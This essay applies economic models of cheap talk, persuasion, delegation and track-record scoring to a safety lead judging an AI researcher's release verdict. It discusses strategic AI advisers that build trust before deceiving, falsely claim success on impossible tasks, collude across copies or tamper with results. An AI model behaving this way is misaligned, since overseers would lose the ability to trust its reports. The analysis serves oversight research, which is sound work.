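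Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosing an adviser's financial interest can leave the person being advised worse off. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. People did not discount these advisers' advice enough, even when they knew about the payment. Advisers whose payment was disclosed also exaggerated more, because they felt they had given fair warning and expected their advice to be discounted.

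Suppose an adviser overstates the value of a jar by $4 when listeners don't know about his payment and by $8 when they do. If listeners subtract $2 from his estimate because they know about the payment, disclosure increases their error from $4 to $6.

Later experiments complicate this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but their advisers had a reputation to protect. They again found that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and also that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Some experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments make it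 unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside a laboratory, the adviser is usually sincere, and the listener has no idea how far the interest has moved the adviser's opinion.

One of the two reasons for exaggerating may also apply to machines. If training rewarded a system for getting its conclusions accepted, it could learn to overstate them to readers who usually discount them. The other reason, feeling excused by a warning, would not apply to a system without a conscience.

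### Separating who pays from who judges

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when whoever wants a good verdict pays for it. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but from the 1970s the companies that issued the bonds paid, and an issuer who disliked one agency's grade could go to another. Investors knew about this arrangement, so the problem was not a lack of disclosure. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so the payments were probably not the only cause.

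Auditors have a similar problem, because their fees come from the companies whose accounts they check. After the Enron scandal, US law stopped accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but the companies still pay for the audit.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence that separation works, from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories then cut their pollution. Since the researchers changed several things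 together, the result doesn't show that separate payment would have been enough without the repeated measurements.

An AI laboratory can recreate the rating agencies' problem without paying anyone. If the team that wants a release also runs the AI researcher, the team can ask several copies and pass on the most favourable report. If each copy has an independent 40% chance of wrongly endorsing a given flawed method, a team that asks five copies has a 92% chance of getting at least one endorsement. So somebody whose work does not depend on the release should choose the system and see every answer. The safety lead's pay should not depend on the launch date either.

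### Whose interests an AI researcher may carry

A novice can usually learn a human adviser's interests by asking who employs him, what shares he owns and which side he has taken in public. An AI researcher has no employer or shares of its own, so the novice has to look elsewhere for at least three kinds of interest.

The first interest is the developer's. An outsider can see which company built the system, what the company sells and whether it gains from the verdict. The invented laboratory built the AI researcher and wants to release the model that the researcher assessed. The safety lead could borrow Oostrom's design and give the system the same evidence twice, once under her laboratory's name and once under a competitor's. If the verdict is more favourable to her own laboratory, she has found a bias. If it isn't, the system may still lean towards finding models safe, whoever made them.

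Using a competitor's system would remove her laboratory's interest but might introduce the opposite one, since competitors gain if her model is late. All the laboratories also gain if the public believes that AI is safe. Goldman worries about this kind of field-wide bias. A research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding, or apply laxer standards than neighbouring fields, and a novice who asks for a second opinion from the same field is unlikely to notice.

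Training can also produce interests that nobody intended, such as the flattering ChatGPT update's apparent interest in approval. Outsiders can seldom see what training rewarded, and developers may not know all of it. But the safety lead can ask what the developers scored and who scored it. She can also tell some copies that she hopes to release the model and others that she hopes to delay it, and see whether the verdict changes. When she asks for the verdict she will use, she should not reveal which answer she wants.

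The third possibility is that the system has aims of its own. The question it is asked may well affect those aims, for example if the next model will replace it. Employment and financial records would not show these aims, and the system cannot be relied on to declare them, so an outsider has little to go on except its conduct. In 2026, developers and outside investigators reported that AI systems had sometimes claimed successes they had not achieved or acted outside their set limits.

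When a developer reports that its own system gave a false account of its work, the report is fairly credible, because the developer gains little by publishing it. Such a report doesn't show that the system has a lasting goal, since training may have happened to reward it for appearing to succeed. A developer that reports nothing may have a better system or may not have checked, so the safety lead should ask what it checked for.

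### What a suspected interest does to the verdict

Even a suspected interest weakens a favourable report as evidence. The AI researcher endorsed 95% of sound methods and 40% of flawed ones when the laboratory tested it, but nothing depended on those verdicts. Suppose an interest leads it to endorse a quarter of the methods it would otherwise reject when a release is at stake. It would then endorse about 96% of sound methods and 55% of flawed ones. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement would drop from 2.4 to 1.75, and an endorsement would raise the safety lead's probability that a method is sound from 0.6 to 0.72 instead of 0.78.

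An interest in release doesn't weaken a rejection as evidence. The system now rejects 3.75% of sound methods and 45% of flawed ones, so a rejection is still 12 times as likely for a flawed method as for a sound one. If the AI researcher gained from a delay instead, its warnings would be weaker evidence, but its endorsements would not. When the safety lead can't tell whether the AI researcher gains from release or delay, she doesn't know which of its verdicts to discount.

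### Are machines less conflicted than people?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that AI systems work without social or economic pressures, which may reduce the conflicts of interest common among human experts. He mentions this as one attraction of letting an AI's verdict replace one's own reasons, a position he goes on to reject.

For some tasks, an AI has less to gain from its advice than a human adviser does. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend one, while a program that reads scans earns no fee. Its developer mostly wants it to be accurate, because hospitals can compare its readings with what surgeons later find. Unlike many human scientists, an AI researcher also has no career to protect and no old theory of its own to defend.

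An AI researcher's developer is under considerable economic pressure, and training can pass that pressure on to the AI. Developers also have much less reason to make a system accurate on questions where nobody will see the answer before the sale. A human scientist with shares in the laboratory might be more biased than the AI researcher, but the safety lead would know about the shares and the direction of the bias.

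## Learning from an adviser with different aims

If a listener knows which way an adviser is biased, and by how much, she can work out how much of his advice to believe. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s with simple games in which an adviser and a listener each act in their own interest and know that the other does too. Many of these games concern cheap talk, which is advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and the listener cannot verify. Colleagues can check some of the AI researcher's report, but its verdict of "no serious fault" is cheap talk.

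### Why a vague answer can tell her more than an exact one

Most later work builds on a game from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The game needs a question whose answer is a number, so suppose the safety lead must also decide how much computing power the new model may use in its first month. The right amount, ω (omega), is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on her scale. The AI researcher knows ω, but the safety lead doesn't. It sends her a message, and she then chooses an amount, *a*.

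Her loss is (a − ω)², so doubling her error quadruples her loss. The adviser's loss is (a − ω − b)², where b is its bias. If b is 0.05, the adviser wants her to choose 0.05 more than the right amount.

If she believes whatever figure the adviser gives, it will report ω + 0.05. She can foresee this and subtract 0.05, but then the adviser does better by adding 0.10, so she should subtract 0.10. Whatever amount she subtracts, the adviser does better by adding 0.05 more than that, so she can't rely on exact figures.

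A vague message can work because it rules out small exaggerations. Suppose the adviser says only which of several ranges ω falls in, and she chooses the middle of that range, which is her best guess. If ω is exactly on the border between two ranges, the adviser must find both messages equally good, or it would misreport values near the border. It wants her to choose the border value plus b, so that point must lie halfway between her two possible choices. This requires the upper range to be 4b longer than the lower one.

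With b = 0.05, each range must be 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three ranges of length ℓ, ℓ + 0.2 and ℓ + 0.4 add up to 1 if ℓ is 0.133. Four ranges can't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2.

| Message | ω lies between | Length | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 and 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middle" | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| "High" | 0.467 and 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

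Suppose ω is 0.40, so the adviser wants her to choose 0.45. If it says "middle" she chooses 0.300, and if it says "high" she chooses 0.733, which is much further from 0.45. So it truthfully says "middle". It would like to raise her choice a little, but saying "high" would raise it too much. Messages about higher values are also vaguer. An adviser that prefers higher choices can be fairly precise about low values, because nobody suspects it of understating them.

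At b = 0.25, each range would have to be 1 longer than the one before it, and 1 is the length of the whole scale. Only one range fits, so the adviser can tell her nothing, even though its aims still partly overlap with hers.

Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of the game takes this form. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem. Three messages are only the best case, because there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser's words carry no information and the listener ignores them, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in the lecture *Cheap Talk*.

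### Her yes-or-no question

The same reasoning applies to the safety lead's main question, which has only two answers. An adviser that wants a release regardless of the facts will always say "go", so its advice gives her no information. Her estimate stays at 0.6, and she waits.

Now suppose that the adviser also dislikes a wrong "go", but considers it only 5 times as bad as a needless delay, while she considers it 50 times as bad. The adviser will recommend a release whenever it thinks the claim is more than 5/6 likely to be true. For simplicity, suppose that the probability it gives the claim is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When it says "go", she learns only that this probability is between 0.83 and 1, or 0.92 on average. She needs 0.98 to release, so she waits, even when the adviser is certain and right. Adding "I really am certain" wouldn't help, because the adviser would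 say that at 0.85 too.

The adviser's "go" would change her decision only if the adviser considered a wrong release at least 24.5 times as bad as a delay, which is about half her own ratio.

These calculations require her to know the adviser's bias. She can interpret "high" only because she knows the adviser leans upwards by 0.05, and "go" only because she knows how much it minds being wrong. Nobody can give the safety lead such figures for the AI researcher. The game also assumes that the adviser knows the truth, but the AI researcher may not know it on this question.

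### How people and language models play

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested the theory on people in a laboratory. As predicted, advisers conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listeners', and average earnings were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But advisers consistently revealed more than predicted. Listeners depart from the theory too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which listeners gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they gave them too little.

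Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the adviser's place. They told each model the value of ω, its bias and the payoffs, and logged 39,569 messages. When left to choose their own messages, the models announced ω plus their bias rather than a vague range. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the figures were within 0.002 of that sum. The models behaved almost the same whether they were told to be honest or to maximise their own payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also measured how much the messages revealed, on a scale where 1 means everything. At b = 0.12 the average was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium.

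A listener who knows b can subtract it from such a report. However, honesty was also the models' best strategy in this experiment. The simulated listener had already learned how each model exaggerated and corrected for it, so a model gained nothing by being vague. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the four that reason step by step before answering stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. The hint raised the models' losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can play strategically when prompted, and that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

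The models' instructions also stated their bias as a number. An aim acquired in training might affect a system's advice differently, and nobody would tell the listener the size of the bias. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies an adviser that learns what to say by trial and error, and shows that payoffs can be higher than in the best equilibrium, even when the adviser and the listener want different things. This is a reason not to treat Crawford and Sobel's ranges as a limit on what any machine can convey.

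A listener who doesn't know an adviser's bias may not be able to learn it from experience alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers afterwards. Without such feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only in conversation, and only with people who were already confident of the true answer. The safety lead can't rely on either effect, because she isn't confident of the true answer and won't learn it in time.

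### Listening or handing over the decision

She could let the AI researcher choose how much computing power to use. Economists call this delegation. It is a form of deference, for which philosophers have worked out formal principles. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a decision-maker does better to hand a decision to a better-informed adviser than to hear the advice and decide herself, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to her uncertainty.

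Crawford and Sobel's game shows why. If the decision-maker ignores the adviser and always chooses 0.5, her average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. If she listens to the adviser's three messages, her average squared error within a range of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, which comes to 0.016 across all three ranges. If she delegates, the adviser always chooses a number 0.05 too high, so her squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. Delegation works better because this small, constant error does less harm than the precision lost in the messages. In this game, delegation beats listening at every bias small enough for the adviser to tell her anything.

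Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser that expects a refusal will propose what she is likely to accept instead of what it thinks best, so she learns less from its proposals.

Dessein's comparison supports letting AI researchers decide only if their bias is small and she knows it is. Suppose she thinks the adviser probably has a bias of 0.05, but there is some chance that its bias is 1, in which case it would choose an amount far above anything that could be right.

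| | Average loss if b is certainly 0.05 | Average loss with an 8% chance that b is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the adviser | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| She listens | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| She delegates | 0.0025 | 0.082 |

Delegating becomes worse than listening when the chance that the adviser has a bias of 1 reaches just under 2%, and worse than ignoring the adviser when it passes about 8%. Listening does better because the person being advised still makes the choice. An adviser with a bias of 1 would always say "high", so she responds to "high" by choosing about 0.69 instead of 0.73. As long as she has the right idea of how likely each kind of adviser is, listening can't leave her worse off on average than ignoring the advice.

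She can make delegation safer by limiting what the adviser may choose. If she caps its choice at 1, an adviser with a bias of 1 will always choose 1, and her average loss from it drops from 1 to about 0.33. Delegation is then worse than ignoring the adviser only if the chance that it has this bias is above about 24%, up from 8% without the cap.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies delegation to an AI that may want to help or to harm, and reaches a similar conclusion. In its example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%. Each patient treated correctly earns 1 point, and each treated wrongly loses 1 point. The decision-maker gives the AI a fact about each patient that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the groups relate to the treatment's success.

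In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who benefit, and the AI reports this, which is worth 0.4 points per patient. In the worst case, the AI says that nobody in the 40% group benefits and that two-thirds of the 60% group do. This matches the known success rate, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the decision-maker can't detect the lie. He treats the whole 60% group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 points per patient. Treating nobody would score zero, so on these figures using the AI is better only if the chance that it is hostile is below 40%.

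Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. A laboratory could copy this by first releasing a new model to 1% of its users. But wrongly treating one patient doesn't harm the others, whereas a serious fault in an AI model might do great damage through a single user. The remedy also requires the decision-maker to know the overall success rate, which the safety lead doesn't know for training methods like the new one.

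### Evidence that an adviser can hide but not fake

In cheap talk, the adviser can say anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed the opposite case in 1981, in which the adviser can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these cases as extremes with many possibilities in between. An AI researcher's report combines the two, because the AI can't easily fake a result that colleagues will rerun but can say anything about what the result means.

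The main finding about evidence of this kind is that silence counts against the adviser. Suppose that a test gives the training method a score between 0 and 1, every score is equally likely, and the adviser wants the safety lead to think well of the method:

1. If she takes silence as a sign of an average score, 0.5, the adviser will show her every score above 0.5.
2. Silence then means a score below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so the adviser will also show scores between 0.25 and 0.5.
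3. Silence now means a score below 0.25, and the same reasoning repeats until the adviser shows every score except the very worst.

She doesn't need to know how biased the adviser is, only that it wants her to think the score is high. But she does need to know that it has a score. If there is an even chance that it never ran the test, it will keep quiet about any score below 0.41, and her best response is to treat silence as a score of 0.41. Even if she is 90% sure that it ran the test, it can hide scores below 0.24.

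A log of experiments that the AI can't edit would remove this excuse. But an AI that knows it must show every result can avoid tests that might turn out badly. The log will then show only that it never ran them, and the reason could be lack of time, poor judgement or a wish not to know.

Verifiable evidence also doesn't help with the last step of the AI's argument, because the AI can show every score honestly and still overstate what they imply.

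### Setting advisers against each other

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) studied a listener with two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn. They showed that consulting both, rather than just one, gains her nothing if the advisers lean the same way but always helps if they lean opposite ways.

Suppose a booster wants a listener to choose 0.05 more computing power than is right, and a sceptic wants her to choose 0.05 less. The booster names a figure first, and the sceptic may then propose a lower one. If the booster says 0.60 and is right, the sceptic would most like her to choose 0.55 and would be equally unhappy with 0.60 and 0.50. A choice below 0.50 would leave the sceptic worse off than 0.60, unless 0.60 was too high. The listener therefore adopts the sceptic's figure if it is more than 0.10 below the booster's, and otherwise keeps the booster's.

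Now suppose that the right amount is 0.55 and the booster exaggerates to 0.60. The sceptic proposes a shade under 0.50, which is almost exactly what it wants, and the listener accepts. The booster had hoped for 0.60 and would have done better by admitting to 0.55. If the booster tells the truth, the sceptic has nothing to gain by objecting. The listener learns the exact amount, although she could trust neither adviser alone. (The argument needs room for a lower proposal, so it breaks down near the bottom of the scale.)

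Marco Battaglini (2002) extended the idea to questions with several parts. An adviser has no reason to mislead on matters its bias does not affect. If two advisers are biased in different directions, the listener can ask each about matters in which it has no stake and combine the answers. *Strategic Communication Games* finds that when two advisers speak in turn about a question with two parts, they can reveal everything only if their biases are opposed.

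Even a single adviser may be candid about something it has no stake in. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller profits equally from either, so the buyer can believe him when he says which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI researcher that wants a release whether or not the model is safe might still say truthfully which of two training methods is safer. The safety lead could use that answer to choose between the methods, but not to decide whether the better one is safe enough. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because a slight preference for one good could change what the seller says.

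Even if two AI advisers both want a model released, a developer could still question them separately and threaten to do something both would hate if their answers differ. Wolitzky calls this method "shooting the senders". Each adviser then does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to. The threat works only if carrying it out would be worse for them than what she would do if she learned the truth. If she responds to disagreement by waiting, an adviser that lies about a fault risks nothing, since she would also have waited if it had admitted the fault. Threatening to scrap the model or retire both advisers might deter them. But each also does best to say "no serious fault" if it expects the other to say so, and two copies of one system may easily tell the same lie.

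Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can work under weaker conditions. For example, a doctor might consult several AI systems, each of which wants good treatment but also favours its own company's drugs. No system shares the doctor's aims exactly, but if every drug company takes part, these biases cancel out when averaged. More generally, the user's aims must be close to some weighted mixture of the systems' aims. If they are, and an aligned system could have led the user to the best choice, she does as well in every equilibrium as she would have with that system.

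In a test of the mixture condition on existing data, some mixture of language models' answers to opinion surveys matched people's answers more closely than any single model's did, across a wide range of questions. This result is evidence about opinions, but not about the aims of systems that advise on their own successors.

Mixing can only cancel out biases that differ, so if every system leans towards finding models safe, any mixture will too. Collina and colleagues also prove a guarantee, under fewer assumptions, for a user who tries out the systems and keeps the one that serves her best. The safety lead can't use this guarantee, because she would have to know which system had given her good advice on questions like this one.

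She might instead have a developer train a sceptic, a system rewarded for every confirmed fault it finds. Its interest would then seem opposed to the AI researcher's. But rewarding a system for finding faults doesn't guarantee that it will aim to find them, and a sceptic also has to know enough to recognise the fault that matters.

### When the adviser chooses the tests

An adviser can steer a listener without lying or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example, in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out but must report its result honestly.

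Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

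The judge gets 70 cases in 100 right, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies this idea to a misaligned AI that advises a person on a series of yes-or-no questions and wants as many "yes" answers as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the person does no better on average than by guessing from what she knew before. If they are related, she may do better, but by at most 50%, and the largest gain the paper demonstrates is about 26%.

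The prosecutor's success rate is the starting probability divided by the probability that the judge requires, or 0.3/0.5. A listener who requires a higher probability is harder to exploit. The safety lead starts at 0.6 and requires 0.98, so an adviser who only chose the tests could get a "go" in at most 0.6/0.98, or about 61%, of such cases. A perfect test would give 60%. The test that reaches 61% passes every sound method and 3% of flawed ones.

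The rule protects her only if she knows the test's error rate. The judge knows how often the investigation implicates an innocent person, but nobody knows how often the AI researcher's tests would pass a flawed version of a model that doesn't exist yet. If she believes the tests pass 3% of flawed methods and they really pass 40%, she will say "go" after a pass even though the probability that the method is sound is only 0.79.

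A record of past verdicts may not reveal the problem. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a newcomer who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all chose their investigations as the one above did, half of those convicted were innocent, and only 20% of defendants were guilty. Similarly, a laboratory that knows only how many of its AI researcher's methods have passed can't tell how many were sound. An adviser that plans further ahead could also give honest verdicts for years to earn trust, then give a dishonest one when it matters.

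Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot tamper with the result, and colleagues can mostly prevent an AI researcher from doing so by rerunning its experiments. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the case where tampering is possible. For example, a central bank's report may be its honest finding or whatever the country's leader told it to publish. For the safety lead, even a perfect test would not be enough if the chance that the AI could write the result itself were above 3%. A pass would then be at most 33 times as likely for a sound method as for a flawed one, and she needs a higher ratio.

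Someone who cannot check an AI researcher's work can have the tests chosen by colleagues who gain nothing if the work passes. These colleagues may choose worse tests, because the AI researcher may know better than anyone else where a fault is likely to be. She could instead let the AI researcher propose tests and have colleagues add their own, including tests it had argued against.

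## Reading a track record

Colleagues can build up a track record for the AI researcher by choosing tests for it and keeping the results. A track record is the last source of evidence on Goldman's list, and he thinks it may be the best one a novice has.

### How a novice can score an expert

Scoring a track record requires knowing the right answers. Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes learn them, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If a forecaster gets many such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has knowledge or a method that they lack.

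A car owner can score a mechanic in the same way, by seeing whether the car starts after the repair he recommended. Goldman adds that experts rarely get such answers right by luck. A doctor, for example, chooses from tens of thousands of medicines. But yes-or-no verdicts are much easier to guess. If 60% of training methods are sound, an adviser that calls every method sound will be right 60% of the time.

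Another drawback of the verdict "no serious fault" is that no later event can confirm it, although people may discover a fault when it causes harm. So the AI researcher's verdicts on earlier models may include mistakes that nobody has found yet.

In *Track Records*, Huang points out that a leading scientist who works only on very hard questions may have a poor record, and that experts can skew their records by choosing which opinions to share. Her own simulation leaves out both problems. In it, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, and they can all see how accurate each other's predictions have been. When they move their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records, instead of relying only on their own tosses, the community becomes less accurate and worse at recognising its best members, because it settles too early on the opinions of a few. The safety lead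 can read records without causing this problem, but her laboratory could cause it by letting its AI researchers adopt the conclusions of whichever has the best record so far.

### Cooke's weights

In 1991 Roger Cooke published a way to turn track records into weights for combining experts' opinions, now known as the Classical Model. Analysts use it for questions such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the steps:

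1. The analyst asks every expert some "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.
2. For each question, the expert gives three figures. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest.
3. These figures mark out four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these percentages by at least as much as she did.
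4. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrower.
5. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

The calibration score punishes overconfidence severely. Suppose three experts each answer 20 seed questions.

| | True values in each of the four ranges | Calibration score |
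|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| Expert 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert 3 was 90% sure that each true value lay between her lowest and highest figures, and she was wrong half the time.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's method of weighting experts scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, and higher than both equal weights and the best expert alone in 27. But the comparison used Cooke's own scores and the same seed questions that had set the weights. This favoured his method and doesn't show how well the weights work on new questions.

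The gain from Cooke's weights looks small for language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested a panel of models on a hard multiple-choice exam. With Cooke's weights, the panel answered 85.9% of questions correctly when given five seed questions per subject and 87.4% when given fifty, compared with about 85.1% for weights based only on each model's accuracy.

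Adding seed questions helps less if the questions resemble one another. If they all concern the same economy in one surprising year, a well-calibrated expert can miss most of them for a single reason. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's model, if the results of every pair of questions have an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions gives more information than about 15 independent ones. A laboratory that has scored its AI researcher on 10,000 questions about one family of models may therefore know much less about it than 10,000 independent questions would show.

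### Thousands of scored trials

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that analysts limit the number of seed questions mainly because experts take time to answer them. Time is much less of a constraint with AI researchers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had proposed 1,601 training methods, at about $4 an hour for each agent.

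Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten alignment failures at a time, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

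Anthropic says the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not worked on, and the improvement held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that worked on a single test did not find methods that carried over to others. In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. That version closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

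On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 human researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result is the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating and reported none of those as results.

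So there is good evidence that such agents can improve a score that somebody has already defined. Chen and colleagues accept that new or rare failures may have no test, which would leave the agents with no score to improve. The safety lead's question includes failures of this kind.

### Research without a score

At about the same time, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research that had no score to improve. They took the main question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original authors then marked the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

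The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had expected errors the agents couldn't fix. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. When AI reviewers objected to the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such method would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

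The AI researcher's claim may involve the same leap. It ran some tests, found no serious fault and concluded that there is none.

Two papers are a small sample. The markers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own favoured approach to the question. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up their more impressive claims when the evidence went against those claims, so their main problem seems to have been poor judgement rather than dishonesty.

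Kirgis and colleagues also doubt a popular kind of track record, AI-written papers that pass peer review. Such papers are easy to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that reviewers accept. Before giving any weight to such a success, the safety lead should ask how many attempts the developer made.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose the safety lead has no results from the laboratory's earlier tests and knows nothing else about the AI researcher's past work. She thinks it is one of four kinds of adviser. She gives a probability of 0.5 to a sound adviser, which does good work and reports it honestly, and 0.3 to an incompetent one, which often gets things wrong. She gives 0.15 to a careless one, which does good work only where somebody can check it, and 0.05 to a strategic one, which says whatever serves its own aims.

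Colleagues now check 100 of its answers, and all are right. Even an incompetent adviser that was right 90% of the time would do this only about once in 38,000 attempts, so she can rule out incompetence on questions like these. But the other three kinds would all give 100 right answers, so she divides the incompetent adviser's 30% among them in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The probability of a strategic adviser rises from 5% to 7%, and another thousand right answers would leave it at 7%.

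Impossible tasks give her different information, because a careless adviser may claim to have completed them. In the developers' tests mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 claimed success on 29% of impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues add that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, so an adviser judged on easy tasks may look more honest than it is.

Suppose a careless adviser would falsely claim success on 29% of impossible tasks, and the AI researcher admits failure on all ten it is given. A careless adviser would do that only about 3% of the time. A strategic adviser might always do it, especially if it could tell that the tasks were tests.

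| Kind of adviser | At the start | After 100 right answers | After 10 honest admissions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 71% | 90% |
| Incompetent | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Careless where nobody can check | 15% | 21% | 1% |
| Strategic | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The AI researcher is now much more likely to be sound, but the 9% chance that it is a strategic adviser is still too high for her decision. Suppose that a strategic adviser says "no serious fault" about every method and that every other kind of adviser always gives the right verdict. The AI researcher's "no serious fault" would then raise her probability that the claim is true from 0.6 to only 0.94. To reach 0.98, she would need the chance of a strategic adviser to be below 3%, and the record so far has raised that chance.

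### Telling the truth until it matters

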